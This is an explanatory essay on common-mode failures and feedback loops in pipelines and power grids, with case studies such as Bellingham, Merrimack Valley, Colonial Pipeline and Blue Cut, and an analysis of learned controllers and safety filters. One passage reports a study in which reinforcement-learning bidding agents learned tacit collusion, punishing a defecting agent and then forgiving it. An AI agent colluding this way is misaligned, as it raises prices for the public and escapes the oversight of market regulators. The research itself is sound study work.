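Because leaks are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. In the following example, a program checks a line every hour, or 8,760 times a year. It gives a false alarm in 0.5 percent of checks without a leak. The line has one detectable leak every two years, and the program catches 90 percent of them. With *d* as the detection rate, *L* now as the number of leaks a year, *f* as the false alarm rate and *N* as the number of checks, the share of alarms that are real is:

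dL / (dL + fN) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 43.8) = 1 percent

The detector is right in 99.5 percent of ordinary checks, yet an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 percent of the time. The table compares this detector with three other invented detectors.

| Design | False alarms a year | Leaks caught a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 43.8 | 0.45 | 1% |
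| A higher threshold, with 0.05% false alarms and 70% detection | 4.4 | 0.35 | 7% |
| Two fully independent detectors that must agree | 0.2 | 0.41 | 65% |
| Two detectors, but a tenth of the first one's false alarms also mislead the second | 4.6 | 0.41 | 8% |

A second leak detector helps mainly when its errors are independent of the first's. If both detectors mistake a pump start for a leak, the second adds little. This is a common-mode failure in the alarm system.

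Machine learning could help here, because a program can learn to recognize an ordinary pump start without raising an alarm. But pressure changes can also break a weak pipe, and a detector that has learned to ignore them may miss the resulting leak. Its designers should therefore test it on leaks that begin during pump starts and valve movements, as well as on leaks that begin when the line is steady.

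### The frozen control system at Bellingham

Olympic Pipe Line Company had leak detection software in 1999, but the alert came after the operator had restarted a ruptured line. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002), a 16-inch pipeline broke at about 3:28 in the afternoon and released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline into a creek. An hour and a half later, the gasoline caught fire along a mile and a half of the creek. The NTSB counted three deaths, those of two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man, and eight other injuries.

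The accident had several causes. A construction crew working on a water treatment plant had damaged the pipe, and according to the NTSB, Olympic did not inspect that work adequately. Olympic had finished a new terminal at Bayview six months before the accident. The NTSB explains that the pipeline could run at much higher pressure than the terminal could take, so Olympic installed three devices to protect the terminal's piping. Restricting the flow into a terminal protects the equipment inside but raises the pressure in the line behind it.

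On the day of the accident, someone added historical records to the SCADA computer running the pipeline. Investigators' slides hosted by PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety regulator, report that the computer then became unresponsive while pressure was building in the line. The operator could not start the extra pumps needed to relieve the pressure. The pipe broke where the pressure had backed up toward Bellingham. When the computer recovered, the operator did not recognize the rupture and restarted the line. He shut it down after the leak-detection software raised an alert and someone in the field reported a smell of gasoline.

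One computer both controlled the pumps and showed the operator the state of the line. When it stopped responding, he could no longer prevent the rupture and lost his best way of noticing it. This is a common-mode connection of the kind that disabled FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. The accident also resembles a system accident because the damaged pipe, the new terminal and the computer work had little to do with one another until they coincided. But better inspection of the construction and a separate computer for data work were ordinary precautions. By the standard Perrow applied to Bhopal, that is a strong reason to call it a component failure accident.

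A learned controller on the same computer would have stopped responding too. A controller at the pump station with its own sensors might have relieved the pressure without the control room, though a conventional automatic controller could have done the same. Learned software also adds to the kind of work that preceded this failure, because engineers move large amounts of historical data to train and update it. They can do this on a copy of the system, away from the computer that operates the line.

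### Sensors on an abandoned main in the Merrimack Valley

On September 13, 2018, high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, Massachusetts. The NTSB reports that the fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to the hospital and damaged 131 buildings. Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, which owned the network, cut off 10,894 customers, and many waited three months for service to return.

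Fourteen regulator stations supplied the network. Each reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound, the pressure that household appliances used. A station had two regulators in a row, a "worker" that normally controlled the pressure and a "monitor" that backed it up. Each regulator measured the pressure in the street main through its own small pipe, called a sensing line. If the measured pressure fell, the regulator opened further.

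The company was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. At the Winthrop Avenue station, the sensing lines of both regulators were still on the old main when a crew cut it off from the network shortly before four o'clock. The failure then took four steps:

1. Pressure in the abandoned main fell, because no gas was entering it.
2. Both regulators opened further to restore the pressure.
3. The extra gas went into the plastic main, so the measured pressure kept falling.
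4. Both regulators opened fully and let high-pressure gas into the network.

The regulators were working properly and applied the right rule, but their measurement came from an abandoned main and no longer reflected conditions in the pipe they controlled. The backup did not help because its sensing line was on the same main.

The company's monitoring center in Columbus, Ohio, received its first high-pressure alarm at 4:04, seven minutes after the recorded pressure began to jump. The operator called a technician at 4:06 but could not close a valve, because the system could only monitor pressures. At 4:30 a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard gas rushing through the regulators and shut off the flow there. At 5:19 another employee still measured 2.5 pounds per square inch at a nearby house, almost six times the normal pressure. Crews finished closing the network's valves at 7:24.

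The company's records made the mistake easy to miss. A supervisor told the NTSB that most older stations had no drawings of their sensing lines and that the old books were sometimes more current than the new drawings. Staff who worked on regulators knew a lot about where the lines ran, but their department was not required to sign the project review, and nobody there did. The company prepared no instructions for moving the Winthrop Avenue sensing lines.

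This was mainly a component failure accident. The path from the abandoned main to the fires was short and foreseeable. ENR, an engineering magazine, reports that the company's owner, NiSource, warned its subsidiaries in 2015, after a sensor problem in Kentucky, that excess pressure could lead to a catastrophe. Tight coupling made the accident so large, since one station could raise the pressure in thousands of homes and the houses had no regulators of their own.

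NTSB's *Merrimack Valley Presentation* recommends protecting low-pressure networks against any single operator error or equipment failure. After the accident, the company installed a high-pressure network with a regulator at each customer's meter. The new mains carry gas at higher pressure, but one faulty station is much less likely to affect many homes. This supports Dulac and colleagues' argument that engineers can make a system safer by decoupling its parts.

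A learned regulator that read only the two sensing lines would probably have made the same mistake, because in its training low pressure would always have meant that the network needed more gas. A controller that also read the network's other pressure sensors could have detected that pressure there was rising while the readings at Winthrop Avenue fell. But so could a simple rule that closes the station when its sensor readings and the others move in opposite directions. More data helps only if the controller or rule has a safe response when the measurements disagree.

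### How Colonial stopped its pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries gasoline, diesel, jet fuel and heating oil from the Gulf Coast as far as New Jersey, and supplies nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. On May 7, 2021, the company shut down all 5,500 miles of its lines because its business network had been hit by ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.

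Colonial's chief executive gave a House committee a timeline of the shutdown in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021). An employee found the ransom note just before 5:00 a.m. and told the control center's supervisor, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and confirmed at 6:10 that every line had stopped. Anyone at Colonial who thought the system was unsafe had the authority to stop work.

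The staff did not know how far the attack had spread, and they wanted to keep it out of the network that controls the pumps and valves. At a U.S. Senate hearing in June, Blount said investigators had so far found no evidence that the attackers had entered that network, but he argued that even a 1 percent chance of such an intrusion justified a shutdown. This is reasonable, because an unnecessary shutdown delays fuel, while an attacker in control of the pumps could burst a pipe.

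For the first days, staff could not monitor the pipeline through its control system. They read gauges by hand and kept the lines under pressure to make the restart quicker. On a stopped line, steadily falling pressure can indicate a leak. Employees drove more than 29,000 miles along the route, over five times its length, because they could not yet rule out a physical attack. They returned a few local lines to manual operation within hours.

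Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million on May 8, and the Justice Department later recovered most of the bitcoin. Blount told the senators that the attackers' decryption tool worked but was not perfect. The company began restarting the whole system on the evening of May 12. Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal for first time* (2021) dates the return to normal operations to May 15. A month after the attack, Colonial was still restoring seven finance systems.

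### Why filling stations ran out

The main lines were down for about five and a half days. At EIA's figure of 2.5 million barrels a day, Colonial's delivery shortfall was at most 14 million barrels, minus whatever it moved on the manually operated lines.

Stored fuel could have covered much of the lost supply. The EIA counted 23.8 million barrels of gasoline in the Lower Atlantic states a week before the shutdown, 9 percent below the five-year average. An analyst told S&P Global that most terminals along the line should have had at least 10 to 15 days of supply, though some might have had less. A smaller, 720,000-barrel-a-day pipeline served part of the same region. Ports could receive fuel by ship, and the government relaxed limits on truckers' driving hours in 17 states and the District of Columbia.

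Some areas had less access to these alternatives. No large refineries operate between Alabama and the mid-Atlantic, and ships could not reach inland towns. After the pipeline restarted, a batch 600 miles from its terminal still needed five days to get there.

Drivers then began to hoard gasoline. S&P Global reported an estimate that they bought about 5 million extra barrels that week, about 8 percent above normal national demand. If they bought most of it in the Lower Atlantic states, they moved about a fifth of the region's gasoline stocks into their own tanks and cans. At the Senate hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said nearly 16,000 stations were without fuel. The average price of gasoline in the Lower Atlantic rose 10 cents in a week, to $2.88 a gallon.

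Empty stations frightened drivers into buying fuel, which emptied more stations. This feedback loop operated at the filling stations rather than in the pipeline, and it shortened the time the stored fuel could last. An estimate of 10 to 15 days' supply assumes that people keep buying at the normal rate.

### Whether the shutdown was a system accident

The case for calling the shutdown a system accident rests on the connection between the business and pipeline networks. Blount said Colonial had not run the whole line manually because it was quicker to repair the "critical IT systems" that the company needed for a restart. So the pipeline depended on the business network, even though the attack apparently never reached the pumps. A company might not expect to need its finance and office systems to keep pumping. The staff also could not tell on the first morning which systems were safe, which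 is a sign of interactive complexity.

The rest of the event does not fit Perrow's theory. A single deliberate attack disabled the business computers, and the main safeguard worked. Trained employees stopped the pipeline in 15 minutes without damaging it or needing to understand the attack first. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators' training led them to make the accident worse.

Loose coupling let Colonial shut down its pipeline. Almost an hour passed between the discovery of the ransom note and the start of the shutdown, and there is no sign that the delay did any physical harm. The Spanish grid operators had only 21 seconds to act in 2025, and they could not have stopped the grid without causing a blackout.

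The shutdown was therefore not a system accident, though it exposed an interaction that might contribute to one. If Colonial had kept pumping while its staff could not track pressures and batches, a leak or a wrong valve position could have combined with the attack in ways they did not understand. The orderly stop prevented that. The shortage was costly, but the company and the government could foresee how it would develop, except perhaps for the scale of the hoarding.

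### The dispute over manual operation

Colonial's staff considered running the whole system by hand but decided against it, perhaps because the company had too few people. The system has about 260 delivery points. Keeping one person at each, in three eight-hour shifts, would take roughly 780 people a day, not counting pump stations or days off. Colonial had about 950 employees across all jobs.

Blount also told the Senate that many of the people who had once run pipelines manually had retired or were about to. He said the company still had the last of that generation, who made limited manual operation possible, and that it would look at building up its ability to operate manually.

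*PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, a commentary by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, describes PHMSA's later allegations about Colonial's planning. Federal rules require a pipeline company to test an internal communication plan that provides adequate means for manual operation. PHMSA alleged that Colonial had not prepared and tested such a plan at six locations between Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Linden, New Jersey. It concluded that the company was not ready for a manual restart and that its "ad-hoc approach" created the potential for more risk to the pipeline.

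The law firm objects to PHMSA's reading of the rule because a company could have a plan for who calls whom without being able to run 5,500 miles of pipe by hand. That is a fair legal point, but PHMSA has the better argument on safety. Staff reading gauges and moving valves at distant sites need to know whom to call and in what order to act, even to restart a few local lines. But a tested plan would probably not have ended the shortage much sooner, because running the whole pipeline by hand would have required so many people.

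The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, had relied on voluntary measures until it issued requirements in late May 2021. Pipeline companies had to report cyberattacks to the federal cybersecurity agency, appoint a coordinator and compare their defenses with official recommendations. Senator Rob Portman pointed out at the hearing that these orders still did not require particular defenses.

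### What a learned controller would have changed

If Colonial had used a learned controller, its staff would have had to confirm before the restart that nobody had altered the controller's parameters or the data it used, in addition to looking for malicious software. A controller can have thousands of parameters, too many to verify by reading them. A company can compare them with a verified copy stored offline, but this does not show whether someone tampered with the training data before the copy was made.

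Learned scheduling could also tie the business and pipeline networks together more closely. A scheduler uses customers' orders, tank levels and perhaps power prices, and much of this information is stored in business systems. If the pumps needed a new schedule every hour, an attack on the business network could stop them within an hour. A schedule fixed several days ahead, with a copy in the control room, would let the line keep running for a while without new orders.

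The restart would have been the hardest part for a learned controller. Blount said the whole pipeline had been down only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000. A controller trained on Colonial's own records would have had almost no examples of starting 5,500 miles of stationary pipe. Its designers could simulate restarts, but the simulations would have to include broken sensors, missing batch records and pumps under local control. Without such training, it would be safer to start the line with a conventional fallback controller and switch on the learned one after flows and pressures had settled.

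A controller could have made the restart harder even if it had been switched off at the time. If it had chosen the pump settings for years, operators would have had less practice at choosing them. The recorded settings might also not suit people working by telephone, because the controller could coordinate small changes at many stations every few seconds, while people need a few steady settings with wide margins. Colonial would have had to work out such settings in advance and practice with them.

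The tools that come with learned control could help with that preparation. A simulator good enough to train a controller could also train new employees to start and stop the line by hand, now that the people who learned on the real pipeline are retiring. The scheduling software could print the position of every batch once an hour. With batches moving at five miles an hour, the latest printed positions would be off by at most about five miles when the line stopped, and employees could read them with every computer switched off.

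## How separate controllers and networks affect one another

A controller that works well alone can cause trouble when thousands of others respond to the same signal. Every device on a grid measures almost the same frequency, and neighboring devices measure almost the same voltage. If they all react at the same threshold, their combined response can exceed the disturbance. In Perrow's terms, the shared threshold is a common-mode connection, and a response that changes the signal creates a feedback loop. The best-documented cases involve conventional automation, but learned controllers would respond to the same signals.

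### Germany's 50.2-hertz rule

Until 2011, solar systems on Germany's low-voltage networks had to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This did no harm while there were few of them, but by 2011 there were so many that they could have removed far more power than the surplus that had raised the frequency. About 9 gigawatts would have shut down, according to the German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services*, and the European grid's reserve could replace only 3 gigawatts.

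The 9 gigawatts are capacity, so the actual loss would have depended on the amount of sunlight. If the solar systems had been producing a third of their capacity when they disconnected, the loss would have used up the whole reserve. At two thirds, Europe would have lost twice as much power as it could replace. The ministry describes a second group of plants, with a capacity of 27 gigawatts, that would have shut down if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz. It treats the two problems separately, but a sudden loss of solar power at 50.2 hertz could have pushed the frequency down toward 49.5 hertz.

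A study revealed the danger before any blackout occurred. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a summary from a German body that writes technical rules for networks, reported that about 315,000 solar systems needed new settings. Technicians would have to visit most of them, at a total cost of 65 to 175 million euros. Some inverters would reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, and others would shut down at different frequencies. If 9 gigawatts of solar power had shutdown settings spread evenly over one hertz, a rise of 0.1 hertz would remove 0.9 gigawatts instead of all 9.

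The government made the changes compulsory in July 2012 through the *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2012). The work took longer than planned because it involved network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that new inverters across Europe have had to respond gradually since 2018, and that this has helped steady the frequency.

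The German problem was large but not very complex. Anyone with a list of shutdown settings and capacities could have found it by addition.

### The Blue Cut Fire

On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut Fire in southern California caused 15 faults on high-voltage lines. Relays correctly cleared one of these faults, at 11:45 a.m., in about four hundredths of a second, but solar plants over a wide area still cut their output by 1,178 megawatts.

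Inverters that misread the frequency account for only about 700 megawatts of the loss, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The fault briefly distorted the voltage wave, and these inverters calculated a frequency of 57 hertz or less, although the real frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. They were set to trip after 10 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle of the current.

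Another 450 megawatts or so were lost when inverters stopped feeding the grid because the voltage was too low, then took about two minutes to return to full output. About 100 megawatts more were lost when equipment tripped on excess internal current. These rounded estimates add up to slightly more than the measured loss, which may be too low because the utility's SCADA system took a reading only about every four seconds.

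NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) counts 26 solar developments and 10 inverter manufacturers, so the plants did not share a supplier. The common cause was a curve and a table of numbers in a NERC standard, which many manufacturers had read as an order to trip immediately at 57 hertz. NERC's investigators thought the standard should only permit a trip at that frequency.

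The manufacturers whose inverters had misread the frequency recommended a short delay before tripping. The delay addressed only one of the causes, and a similar event elsewhere could have different ones. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* (2023) describes another widespread loss of solar power, this time in Utah in April 2023, almost seven years later.

### Data centers in Virginia

Electricity consumers can also disconnect at the same time. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* analyzes the sudden loss of about 1,500 megawatts of data-center load on July 10, 2024. NERC doesn't name the state, but the law firm Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) identifies it as Virginia and says the loss involved 25 substations.

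The event began when a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment at each end of the line then tried three times to reconnect it. This is sensible because many faults are temporary, but this one was permanent. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds.

Many of the data centers had controls that counted the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they switched the data center to backup power and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid at that moment. Most of it stayed disconnected for hours.

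NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the data centers' counting. Both controls worked as designed. Grid operators had not anticipated the loss, and the counters belonged to their customers. The event fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity much better than the German case does, though its consequences were mild. The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage down from a peak 7 percent above normal.

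A much larger loss followed two years later in the same utility's area. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that about 3,800 megawatts of data-center load disconnected on July 22, 2026, after a conductor came loose on another 230-kilovolt line. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a slide deck that includes findings from the utility, Dominion, gives a first wave of 2,970 megawatts and a second of 1,099 megawatts 67 seconds later.

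According to PJM, the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, which caused the second. That resembles the loop in Spain in 2025, except that consumers rather than power plants disconnected. However, Dominion's timeline also shows the damaged line reconnecting to the fault 15 and 10 seconds before the second wave. The resulting voltage dips may also have contributed. The findings are still preliminary. This time the loop stopped, as capacitor banks that had been raising the voltage disconnected and operators took further steps to lower it.

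### Ten batteries and one shortfall

The same kind of trouble can arise without a fault or a bad measurement. Suppose a grid is 100 megawatts short and has ten batteries, each of which can supply or absorb up to 100 megawatts. Each battery's controller reads the shortfall and supplies the full 100 megawatts. By the next reading, the batteries have added 1,000 megawatts and the grid has a 900-megawatt surplus.

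All ten controllers then switch to charging at full power, which turns the surplus into a shortfall of 1,100 megawatts. The next correction produces another surplus of 900 megawatts, and the cycle repeats. Any one of these controllers would have solved the problem perfectly on its own.

If *n* batteries each correct a share *g* of the imbalance *e*, and none reaches its limit, the next imbalance is:

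e′ = (1 − n × g) × e

| Share each battery corrects | First correction | Second correction | Third correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 900 MW surplus | 1,100 MW short | 900 MW surplus |
| 20% | 100 MW surplus | 100 MW short | 100 MW surplus |
| 15% | 50 MW surplus | 25 MW short | 12.5 MW surplus |
| 10% | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
| 5% | 50 MW short | 25 MW short | 12.5 MW short |

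Batteries that share a correction equally can remove a shortage or surplus in one step, but someone has to know how many batteries there are to set each one's share. Ten batteries that each correct 10 percent of the imbalance remove all of it. If ten more join with the same setting, the number of batteries times each one's share (*n* × *g*) rises from 1 to 2, and the grid swings between shortage and surplus indefinitely. A central computer can avoid this by assigning each battery its share, as automatic secondary control does with power plants.

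When readings arrive late, the share of an imbalance that each battery can safely correct is smaller. Suppose the ten batteries each correct 10 percent of the imbalance, but their readings are one step old. The grid is short by 100 megawatts for two steps, balanced for one, in surplus by 100 for two, balanced for one, and then short again. If each battery corrects only 2.5 percent, the shortfall shrinks from 100 megawatts to 75, 50 and 31. Smaller corrections act more slowly, but they leave a margin for late data and uncounted batteries.

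In November 2025, Swissgrid advised market participants to adjust in fractions to prevent oscillations. At the time, it published the national imbalance about 15 minutes late and hoped to reduce the delay to about 7 minutes. The new rules allow a trading company to be out of balance by up to 50 megawatts, depending on its collateral. Ten companies reacting fully to the same published imbalance could together move 500 megawatts, about four times the average Swiss imbalance.

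Household equipment can synchronize too. *Functional role of synchronization* (2025) describes how a large group of water heaters could begin switching on together and cause huge surges in consumption. Its remedy includes giving each heater some information about the whole group, which none of the ten batteries had.

### Electric cars and prices that respond

Prices can prevent some of this crowding. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) simulated 100 German households on one local grid, half of them with an electric car that charges when power is cheapest. When prices were fixed in advance, all the cars charged in the same cheap hours. The local peak, averaged over the busiest 1 percent of hours and adjusted for the growth in consumption, rose by 260 percent.

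When the simulated prices rose in response to charging, the cars spread their charging over more hours and the peak grew by only 5 percent. Hirth found that 34 of 38 earlier simulation studies had kept prices fixed, so much of the literature probably exaggerates the problem. The result also suggests that many controllers following one signal do not always produce a surge, because a price that changes as they act can coordinate them.

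But the cars in this model have perfect foresight, and the prices already include everyone's response, which real software has to forecast. A forecast learned from years with few electric cars could leave out the effect of charging on prices, which is close to Hirth's bad case. A national price also cannot prevent new peaks on streets where far more people own electric cars than elsewhere, and Hirth's simulations still produced them there.

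### Gas and electricity in Texas

During severe cold in February 2021, power cuts in Texas hit some of the gas facilities that supplied the state's power plants. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was short of generation and ordered utilities to cut off customers to keep the grid from collapsing. The cuts began early on February 15, lasted almost three days and reached 20,000 megawatts. Gas wells and processing plants that lost power produced less gas, which left some power plants with less fuel and worsened the electricity shortage.

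Utilities had lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, to spare from power cuts. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), most of the gas production and processing facilities that investigators surveyed were not on those lists. ERCOT decided how much load to cut but not which circuits, and it had not anticipated how the cuts would affect the gas supply.

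Nobody knows how much the deliberate power cuts reduced gas production. FERC's *Final Report on February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021) attributes 21.5 percent of the decline in production to power losses, but this includes losses from power lines that the storm brought down. The deliberate cuts were probably not the main cause of the power plant failures. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel supply problems, 60 percent had already failed or reduced output before the cuts began, and frozen equipment caused more plant failures than lack of fuel did.

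Power losses caused 18.1 percent of the lost gas production in the 24 hours to 9 a.m. on February 15, and 21.6 percent on the worst day, two days later. The share hardly changed, but total losses grew, so the power cuts may well have added to them. A pipeline's linepack can delay the effect of lost production on power plants, which makes this kind of loop slower than the one in Spain but harder to notice.

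The crisis also weakened a second safeguard, automatic load shedding, for which Texas utilities have to reserve at least a quarter of their load. The deliberate cuts were so large that operators had to use some of the reserved circuits, so two safeguards that appeared separate depended partly on the same ones. The circuits already cut would have been unavailable for automatic shedding in a sudden emergency.

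At least 210 people died during the event, and FERC and NERC connect most of the deaths to the power outages. The toll is far above Perrow's estimate of one to two dozen for a blackout of this length. The extreme cold explains much of the difference, but it also makes a long blackout more likely.

A learned controller that chose which customers to cut off could repeat the Texas mistake of cutting power to gas facilities if its simulator did not include the gas network. It would treat disconnecting a gas plant the same as disconnecting a shopping center that uses as much power. An accurate list of protected circuits would prevent this with any kind of controller. In June 2021, Texas passed a law creating a committee to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities.

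### Flaws that learned controllers share

Learned controllers can share a flaw because they come from one vendor or were trained on the same data or in the same simulator. Several companies may also adapt the same base model, a large model that another company has already trained. Any of these can become a common-mode cause. Having many suppliers does not rule out a shared failure, since inverters from ten manufacturers failed together in the Blue Cut Fire.

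Suppose ten controllers each make a serious mistake in 1 percent of unusual situations. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least five go wrong in the same situation is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten are copies with the same flaw and the same inputs, the chance is 1 in 100. Tests of a single controller would give the same 1 percent error rate in both cases. To find the difference, engineers have to run the controllers through the same situations and compare their mistakes.

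A shared flaw would also be harder to find in learned controllers than in the German inverters. The inverters had a written threshold, so engineers could add up the capacity of those that shared it. A neural network may react to a combination of frequency, voltage and recent history that isn't listed in any settings file.

One advantage of shared software is that a vendor may be able to correct every copy remotely, whereas German technicians had to visit most of the solar systems they changed. But a remote connection also lets one bad update or one attacker reach every copy. Clean Energy Wire reports that Germany's information security office has warned of possible Chinese interference because many inverters come from China.

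The events in California and Virginia are direct evidence that separate devices with similar settings can disconnect together. None of them involved a shared flaw in learned controllers, so the risk that such a flaw could make those controllers fail together is an inference from conventional equipment. The inference is fairly strong, because copies of a neural network repeat the same errors as reliably as devices with the same threshold.

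### Controllers that learn from one another

Training could also create the problem in the ten-battery example. If a company trains each controller in a simulator with only one battery, the best policy is to correct the whole shortfall. All ten controllers would pass their tests, then produce a 900-megawatt surplus when they responded to the same shortfall.

Training the ten controllers together fixes this, because each would learn to correct about a tenth of the imbalance. Suppose that five batteries are then out of service for a month while all ten controllers keep learning from the grid's data. With only five batteries responding, the best share is a fifth, and all ten controllers learn it. When the other five batteries return, the ten together correct twice the imbalance (*n* × *g* = 2), so it swings back and forth without end. This happens even though nobody has changed the software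 and every controller has adapted correctly to what it observed.

Researchers have seen this general kind of instability in training. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 20 agents and a manager, all of which learned, to control the lines of a simulated 14-substation grid. The researchers had to limit the size of each learning step and update the neural networks' training targets more slowly to keep training stable. Programmers often need similar measures with a single agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the instability came from the agents' effects on one another. The distant overloads in the multi-agent benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues are clearer evidence of interaction.

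Learned agents can also adapt to one another in ways that benefit them but not the public. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained four agents to sell power in a simulated seven-bus market to test whether they would learn tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement. Each agent set its own asking prices, observed the resulting market prices and its own profit, and learned to earn more. The agents could not message one another, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

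High prices alone would not prove collusion, because a seller behind a congested line can charge more without colluding. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore forced one agent to abandon its learned strategy and bid for the highest immediate profit. In two of the three markets they tested, other agents lowered their bids, which reduced the first agent's profit, and later raised them again. This pattern looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, and it disappeared when the researchers retrained the agents with little memory and little weight on future profit.

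Prices were also high in the third market, but the other agents did not respond in this way. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute those prices to line congestion. Congestion probably also explains part of the high prices in the first two markets, since bids did not consistently fall when the agents lost their memory.

Several features of the experiment favored collusion. The researchers started from a test market where strong collusion was known to be possible, kept demand constant, and chose the three most informative of 18 versions for the full tests. During training, the software that evaluated each agent's bids could also use information about the other agents, which real competitors would not normally share. The experiment shows that learned bidders can develop coordinated behavior that nobody programmed, but not how often this would happen in a real market.

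Bids affect grid operations because they help determine which plants run. If bidding agents change their strategies together, they can change the flows on the lines as well as the price. A dispatch controller that learned from their old bids may then forecast those flows badly, although this is an inference, since the simulated market had no learned dispatcher. The Swissgrid autopilot and the companies whose reactions it has to forecast are closer to a live example.

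## Limits, fallbacks and rules for learned controllers

Engineers can limit what a learned controller does, block its dangerous commands, or switch to a simpler controller when something looks wrong. Perrow's theory gives a reason to distrust such safeguards, because each adds parts and connections that can fail in new combinations. Dulac and colleagues think this argument is too broad.

### Whether safeguards have to add complexity

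Their main objection is that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They prefer to remove a hazard or make it much less likely by simplifying a design, decoupling its parts or adding interlocks, which prevent an action until conditions are safe. One of their examples is a connector that fits only the right socket, which prevents a wiring error without adding a part. They also argue that engineers can limit the harm from an accident without predicting its cause, just as a lifeboat is useful whatever made the ship sink.

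The objection is somewhat unfair to Perrow, who also recommended making dangerous systems more linear and more loosely coupled. Dulac and colleagues admit that designers can use his two axes to identify what to reduce. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much is lost by simplifying. Both sides accept that complex, tightly coupled designs are often more efficient, but Dulac and colleagues believe, without testing it on grids, that simpler ones can usually do the same basic job.

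Their argument doesn't justify every safeguard either, because they rank protection systems and redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. A filter or a fallback controller is a protection system, while a fixed cap on a battery's output is closer to the connector. The table sorts the main measures by their effect on the features in Perrow's two lists.

| Measure | Feature it eases | Feature it can worsen |
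|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Little slack, by keeping lines below their limits | Multiple and interacting controls |
| Bounds on authority | Interconnected subsystems, because an error has less reach | Limited substitutions, because the controller can help less in an emergency |
| Fallback controller | Only one method | Multiple and interacting controls |
| Running in parallel | Limited understanding | None while the controller has no authority |
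| Formal verification | Limited understanding | None directly |
| Storage | Little slack | Multiple and interacting controls, because each battery has its own |
| Planned islanding | Interconnected subsystems | Little slack within each island |

### Filters that correct a command

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the equipment. If the command would break a limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives the formula for a single linear limit, b·u ≤ c:

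u* = u − b × max(0, b·u − c) / |b|²

Here *u* is the list of proposed commands, *c* is the room left under the limit, and *b* lists how much of that room each unit of each command uses. For example, a controller might order 100 extra megawatts from one plant and 50 from another when a line has room for 100 more. Each extra megawatt adds 0.8 megawatts to the line if it comes from the first plant and 0.6 if it comes from the second. The orders would add 110 megawatts to the line, so the filter reduces them to 92 and 44.

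The line is then exactly at its limit, but the plants produce 14 megawatts less than the controller intended. Other plants have to make up the difference, and this can cause a new problem if the filter covers only one limit.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a filter in Grid2Op, the simulator used in the French grid contests. The filter simulated the next step and replaced any action that would load a line above 98 percent of its limit with doing nothing. Malik disconnected a line on a 14-substation grid and averaged the results over 20 episodes of up to 200 steps each.

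| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load, as share of limit | Rejected actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned agent with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The two-level agent chose broad goals for the grid's topology and left the feasibility check to the filter. The agent survived every episode and rarely needed correction.

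Lines still reached 114 percent of their limits when the filter corrected the ordinary agent, although Malik describes safety under the filter as independent of the agent's quality. This is probably because doing nothing can also be dangerous. After an outage, a line may already be overloaded, and the agent's only alternative to doing nothing was to disconnect another line. If neither option is safe, the filter cannot supply one that is. Agent quality also mattered in a test without forced outages, where a random agent with the filter survived 102 steps and a trained agent without it survived 164.

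Malik also moved the agents to a larger grid without retraining them. Every version survived all 200 steps there, including the one with neither a filter nor a second level. Those steps covered less than 17 simulated hours, so the test was too easy to show whether the filter helped.

A filter that checks only the next step can accept an action after which no later action can keep the system within its limits. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a predictive filter, which plans several steps ahead. The filter changes the command as little as possible while keeping every predicted state within its limits and the last one inside a region that engineers have shown to be safe. It needs more computation than a one-step filter and an accurate model of the system, including a correct list of lines.

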